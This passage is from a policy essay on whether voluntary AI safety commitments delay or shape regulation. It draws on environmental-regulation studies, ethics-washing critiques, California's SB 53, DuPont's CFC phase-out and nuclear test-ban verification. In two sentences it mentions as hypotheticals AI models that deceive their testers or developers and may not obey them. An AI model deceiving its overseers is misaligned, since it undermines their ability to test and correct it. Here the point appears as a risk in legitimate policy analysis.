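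Some voluntary safety work is harder to take back. If a company publishes a method for testing whether a model can help make a weapon, others can keep using it whatever the company does next. Campaigners deciding whether to stop campaigning should give such work more weight than a promise about future conduct.

Even a lasting voluntary commitment can do harm if it delays a better rule. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) presents a model of companies, regulators and boycotts in which self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. A two-year delay matters much more for AI than for a technology that changes slowly.

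### Experiments on voters, activists and officials

These models assume that people want less regulation once companies have acted. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested this assumption in experiments on voters, activists and government officials, all of whom can press for environmental rules. The experiments measured how each group responded when companies restrained themselves through voluntary environmental programmes. The Audubon Society, which campaigns to protect birds, helped the researchers reach the activists.

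Relatively modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. The results for activists and officials are the most worrying, since they would normally propose or enforce such rules.

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found that companies' announcements of changes could increase people's support for a law rather than reduce it. Their two studies covered practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs, and the effect depended on people's political views. One possible reason is that a company's action alerts people to a problem they had not thought of as needing a law.

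The two findings may be compatible, because the researchers asked about different laws. Malhotra and colleagues looked at whether a modest voluntary programme reduces demand for a much stricter law. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require everyone to do what some companies were already doing. If both results carry over to AI, company safety frameworks would make it easier to pass a law requiring frameworks and harder to pass one that lets a regulator block a release. California's experience fits this pattern, since SB 1047 failed and the milder SB 53 passed, but the two bills differed in many other ways.

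Nobody seems to have run an experiment like these on AI, though it would not be difficult. Researchers could tell one group of voters that no developer has a safety framework, another that some do and a third that all do, then ask each group about both a disclosure law and a licensing law. Existing polls on AI regulation can't be used to answer the question because they don't vary what respondents are told about the companies' own efforts.

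For now, the best guess is that voluntary AI safety work reduces demand for political action less than the environmental programmes did at their strongest. Participation is patchy, and developers with no safety framework or a poor one regularly make the news. After three years of published commitments, American voters still put AI companies among the industries they most wanted Democrats to crack down on.

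### The charge of ethics washing

Critics call it *ethics washing* when a company uses talk of ethics to look responsible and put off binding rules. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger helped popularise the term in 2019, after serving on the European Commission's expert group on AI. He had worked on a list of uses that Europe should never allow, and complained that other members, many of them from industry, had insisted on softer language. He thought companies were encouraging ethical debates to buy time.

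Griffin (2023), in *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*, criticizes the White House pledges on similar grounds. Griffin, who led public policy at Mozilla, compares them to a handshake agreement because they had no penalties or watchdog. She also objects that large technology companies dominated the discussions, while academics and civil society groups had little say in the text.

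The best reply is that a voluntary measure can do harm in this way only if it displaces something better. Congress was not close to passing a law on frontier AI in July 2023, so the pledges did not obviously replace one. Three months later, President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers of the largest new models to give the government their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but that resulted from an election rather than from the companies' pledges. Regulation also followed in Metzinger's case. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 refers to the expert group's guidelines and bans some uses of AI outright, including the social scoring of citizens that Metzinger had wanted to forbid.

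This reply doesn't clear the companies, because critics can answer that Congress might have moved faster without the 2023 pledges, and nobody can test that. But a company trying to prevent a law often has to mention its voluntary measures to lawmakers, which leaves evidence. Maxwell and colleagues cite a report that the chemical company Union Carbide had used its industry's Responsible Care programme as a reason to refuse stricter practices.

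OpenAI's proposals are evidence of the same kind. In March 2025 it proposed that the federal government form a voluntary partnership with AI companies and give them relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. That August it asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as meeting California's requirements if they had signed either of two voluntary agreements, the EU's code of practice on AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had a reasonable argument that 50 sets of state rules would be hard to follow, but in both cases it offered cooperation with one government as a reason for another to require less of it, as the theory describes.

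OpenAI had also taken different positions in public and in private. In 2022 it told EU officials that GPT-3, then its best-known language model, was not in itself a high-risk system and so should escape the AI Act's heaviest duties, according to documents TIME obtained and published in June 2023. By then, Sam Altman was touring the world calling for AI regulation. This is not proof of bad faith, since a company can consistently favour some rules and oppose others. But a company's general statement in favour of regulation gives legislators very little evidence of how it will treat a particular bill.

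Lyon warns that voluntary programmes run by governments can also give companies more reason to fight a strict proposal, if they expect a gentle programme to follow its defeat. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed an energy tax, abandoned it after fierce opposition, and then launched voluntary energy-efficiency programmes. Lyon's argument also applies to an AI company that expects another round of pledges if a bill fails.

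### Power or safety

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, objects to how people frame the whole debate. It argues in its 2025 report that the contest over AI is "a fight about power, not progress". It thinks the industry profits at working people's expense by controlling information and infrastructure. It also thinks the best-known accounts of AI risk, whether about technical bias or human extinction, are often remote from working people's lives.

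A developer could test every model thoroughly, publish everything it found and still use its technology to push down wages or overload a town's water supply. Better testing would not help the people affected. It might even hurt their cause by making the company look like a responsible steward of a technology they never agreed to.

AI Now therefore wants campaigns to start from harms people can already see. It recommends opposing data centres, cuts to public services made in the name of AI efficiency, and software that uses personal data to set each customer's price or each worker's pay. It also calls for more worker organising and a "zero-trust" policy agenda. It cites the Netherlands and Chile, where community campaigns led to pauses in data centre construction, as evidence that local pressure works.

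This has held up well as political advice. In November 2026 American voters backed restrictions on data centres in nearly every local ballot, while frontier safety laws advanced mainly through small professional groups. Those groups still got three state laws passed, which suggests that a campaign can succeed without mass appeal if its request is modest enough.

AI Now's account of the danger is incomplete, because some risks would remain whoever held the power. If a trade union, a city council or an elected government owned the most capable model in the world, it would still need to know whether the model was deceiving its testers, and distributing the profits more fairly would not help it find out. That takes technical work, and at present many of the people who know how to do it are at the companies AI Now distrusts.

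AI Now could accept all this and still say that people outside the companies should decide which risks are worth taking. The reply does little to answer this argument, because technical knowledge can help estimate how likely a disaster is but can't settle how much risk the public should have to bear for somebody else's profit.

### How company policies became law

Peter Wildeford, the policy analyst who had spoken to many of the signers of *Pacing the Frontier*, argues for starting with voluntary commitments. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written during the Paris summit of February 2025, he says good rules are hard to write for a technology whose harms nobody has studied properly. He cites America's National Environmental Policy Act, whose reviews can hold up clean energy projects for years. If companies try a practice first, legislators can see whether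 it works before they require it.

He describes a sequence that begins with one company's internal policy. Groups of companies then make similar promises to governments, the practices that work become normal in the industry, and legislators write them into law if too few companies follow them.

SB 53 fits this sequence closely. It lists ten subjects that a large developer's published framework must cover. The table compares them with the safety policy Anthropic had in October 2024, almost a year before the act passed.

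| SB 53 requires the framework to cover | Anthropic's policy, October 2024 |
|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | A section on capability thresholds |
| Safeguards that depend on test results | A section on assessing safeguards |
| A review of tests and safeguards before release | Decisions by the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| The use of outside assessors | A section on external input |
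| Security for unreleased model weights | Security standards that rise with capability |
| The response to serious incidents | Procedures for security incidents and severe jailbreaks |
| Internal governance | A section on internal governance |
| When and how to revise the framework | A process for changing the policy |
| The use of national and international standards | No section of its own |
| Risks from models used inside the company | No section of its own |

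Eight of the ten have a clear counterpart. Anyone writing a law about dangerous capabilities might have thought of thresholds and safeguards independently, but the shared wording suggests a link. The phrase "unreleased model weights" appears in the White House pledges of 2023, the Seoul commitments of 2024 and SB 53.

The parts of SB 53 that make it enforceable came from outside the companies' frameworks, none of which included fines payable to a state. The act's anonymous reporting channel and whistleblower protections resemble what staff asked for in the Right to Warn letter, so collective action probably also contributed to the text.

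SB 53 made the companies' promises about disclosure legally binding, but their most demanding promise at Seoul, to hold back a model that was too risky, is still voluntary. The act does not cover military contracts, wages or electricity bills, which were never part of the companies' frameworks. Legislators who start from a company's policy may find it hard to address subjects the company left out.

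Voluntary practices can also acquire legal force in court. Wildeford points out that judges often look at what similar companies do when deciding whether a company was negligent. In a well-known American case from 1932, two tugboats, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, had lost their barges in a storm. They had no working radios, so they missed forecasts that would have led them to take shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. If one AI developer shows that a safeguard is practical and cheap, an injured person could use that evidence against a rival that didn't use it.

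Wildeford concedes that companies can drop their promises when circumstances change, that competition gives them reason to, and that a bad enough accident would leave nobody to learn from it. He also doubts that there will be decades to turn good practice into law, as there were in aviation, and he treats voluntary commitments as a first step that binding rules need to follow.

Even in aviation, regulation began earlier than this comparison implies. In 1926, when American commercial flying had barely started, Congress gave the federal government power to license pilots and certify aircraft. Industry leaders had asked for the law because they thought people would not fly until the government made flying safer. This history is therefore at least as good an argument for early legislation as for a long voluntary period.

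### Companies that want the law

The aviation industry's request was not unusual, because a strict rule can help a company that is already prepared for it. Lyon's best example is DuPont, the largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. In 1987 an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, called for halving production by 1999. The next year, after new evidence of damage, DuPont volunteered to stop making CFCs. In 1990 governments tightened the treaty to require a complete phase-out by 2000.

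According to Lyon, many people credited DuPont's decision with bringing about the stricter treaty. By volunteering, DuPont had shown governments that industry could manage without CFCs at a reasonable cost. It also gained the most from the change, since it was well ahead in developing alternatives. Lyon distinguishes this from the chemical industry's Responsible Care program. An industry that acts together is often trying to prevent a law, whereas a single company that goes further than its rivals may be hoping for one.

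Anthropic's support for SB 53 looks more like DuPont's strategy. When Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, it said the requirements would formalise what it and several other developers already did. It also warned that without a law, companies might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Five months later Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, citing competition as one reason.

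Anthropic's lobbying went beyond bills that suited its existing policies. In June 2025 Dario Amodei publicly opposed a plan in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, calling it too blunt. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the plan the following month. State officials of both parties and children's safety groups had also fought it, so Anthropic deserves only a small part of the credit.

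Rivals say that Anthropic wants rules that would burden its competitors. The DuPont case suggests that even if this is true, it is not a good reason to reject the rules, because the ozone layer benefited whatever DuPont's motives were. But Lyon warns that a legislator who mainly wants to help a local company could use the company's example to justify a rule that keeps out competitors and protects nobody. The sensible test is whether a rule would reduce the danger if a different company had proposed it.

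Strong voluntary measures can also put a company at a disadvantage. Maxwell, in *Self-regulation and Regulatory Discretion*, argues that a company with low compliance costs may prefer to avoid standing out in its industry. If it adopts strong measures voluntarily, it reveals how cheaply it can comply, and regulators may enforce a later law more strictly against it. A developer that found an inexpensive way to contain its models could therefore have a reason not to disclose the cost. Legislators could reduce this problem by giving companies credit for early action. Lyon notes that when the American government promised such credit for cutting greenhouse gases, it created a group of companies with a stake in mandatory limits, since the credits would be valuable only if limits were imposed.

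### Self-policing works better when somebody is watching

Law may also make companies more likely to keep their voluntary commitments. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to police themselves under a federal policy that reduced penalties for companies that found, reported and fixed their own violations. The study examined which of these sites later complied better.

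Sites were more likely to keep their commitment when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment, perhaps because some of those companies only wanted to placate the regulator. Sites with poor compliance records were also significantly less likely to keep it. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation is useful but cannot replace enforcement that deters companies from breaking the law.

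This complicates the two-company game, in which a big enough penalty alone made both companies hold back. A penalty may still be necessary for a company that doesn't care about safety, but routine inspection may achieve more than threats with one that does. Ruvinsky writes in *Virtue or Else* that regulators' "watchful eyes" matter more than their "shaking fists" in getting companies to keep promises to police themselves. Short told Ruvinsky that activists can provide "another set of eyeballs". An AI company's staff or the outside experts who grade it could do the same.

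In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short found that sites that committed to police themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and that regulators then inspected them less. Voluntary practice replaced some public supervision, with good reason, but only at sites with clean records. They found no such improvement at sites with a history of violations.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because air pollution inspectors had legal limits to enforce and years of records to help them judge which sites to trust. California's frontier AI law has been in force for less than a year, so regulators have almost no compliance history, and a developer's published grades are a poor substitute. It would be premature for a government to relax its supervision of any AI company because of good promises. The finding about bad records also suggests that voluntary programmes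 will have the least effect on the developers that most need to improve.

### What political action needs from engineers

Political action is also insufficient on its own. A legislature can forbid companies to release a model that deceives its developers, and a union can strike until managers agree to fix one, but someone still has to do the technical work of finding and removing the deception.

A law can push engineers to solve a problem they would otherwise have left alone. In 1970 Congress required carmakers to cut the main pollutants in exhaust by about 90% within roughly five years, although nobody yet had a practical way to do it. The companies protested and got the deadline extended, but by 1975 catalytic converters were standard on most new American cars, and voluntary effort had produced nothing comparable before the law.

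Congress could limit car exhaust because engineers already knew how to measure it. An inspector could attach a car to a machine and read off the grams of pollutant per mile. There is no equivalent measure of whether an AI system will obey its developers when it has a chance not to. Biological weapons are a better understood danger, but even there Anthropic could not show from its tests whether the risk was high or low. If legislators limit something nobody can measure, companies will argue over what the limit means and officials will struggle to prove that anyone has broken it.

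Even a pause on the most dangerous work would depend on technical research. It would not require anyone to know how to make a model safe, but countries will not keep to a pause for long unless they can check that their rivals are keeping to it too. Nuclear test bans are a precedent. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, largely because they could not agree on how to tell a small explosion from an earthquake or how many inspections to allow. Governments then funded decades of research on earthquakes, which made a worldwide monitoring system possible, and in 1996 they agreed a treaty banning all tests. Although the research made a complete ban easier to check, the treaty has still not come into force, because several countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified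 it.

A treaty on AI would need similar research on detecting large training runs and tracking the chips used for them. *Pacing the Frontier* asked governments to support this kind of research, which would help even campaigners who distrust everyone who signed it.

Engineers at universities and government laboratories can also develop safety tests, so this work need not be voluntary or done by AI companies. The UK's AI Security Institute already employs people who develop such tests, but it has no legal right to examine a model before release and depends on developers for access. Parliament could give it that right, and the institute would then need enough skilled staff to use it.
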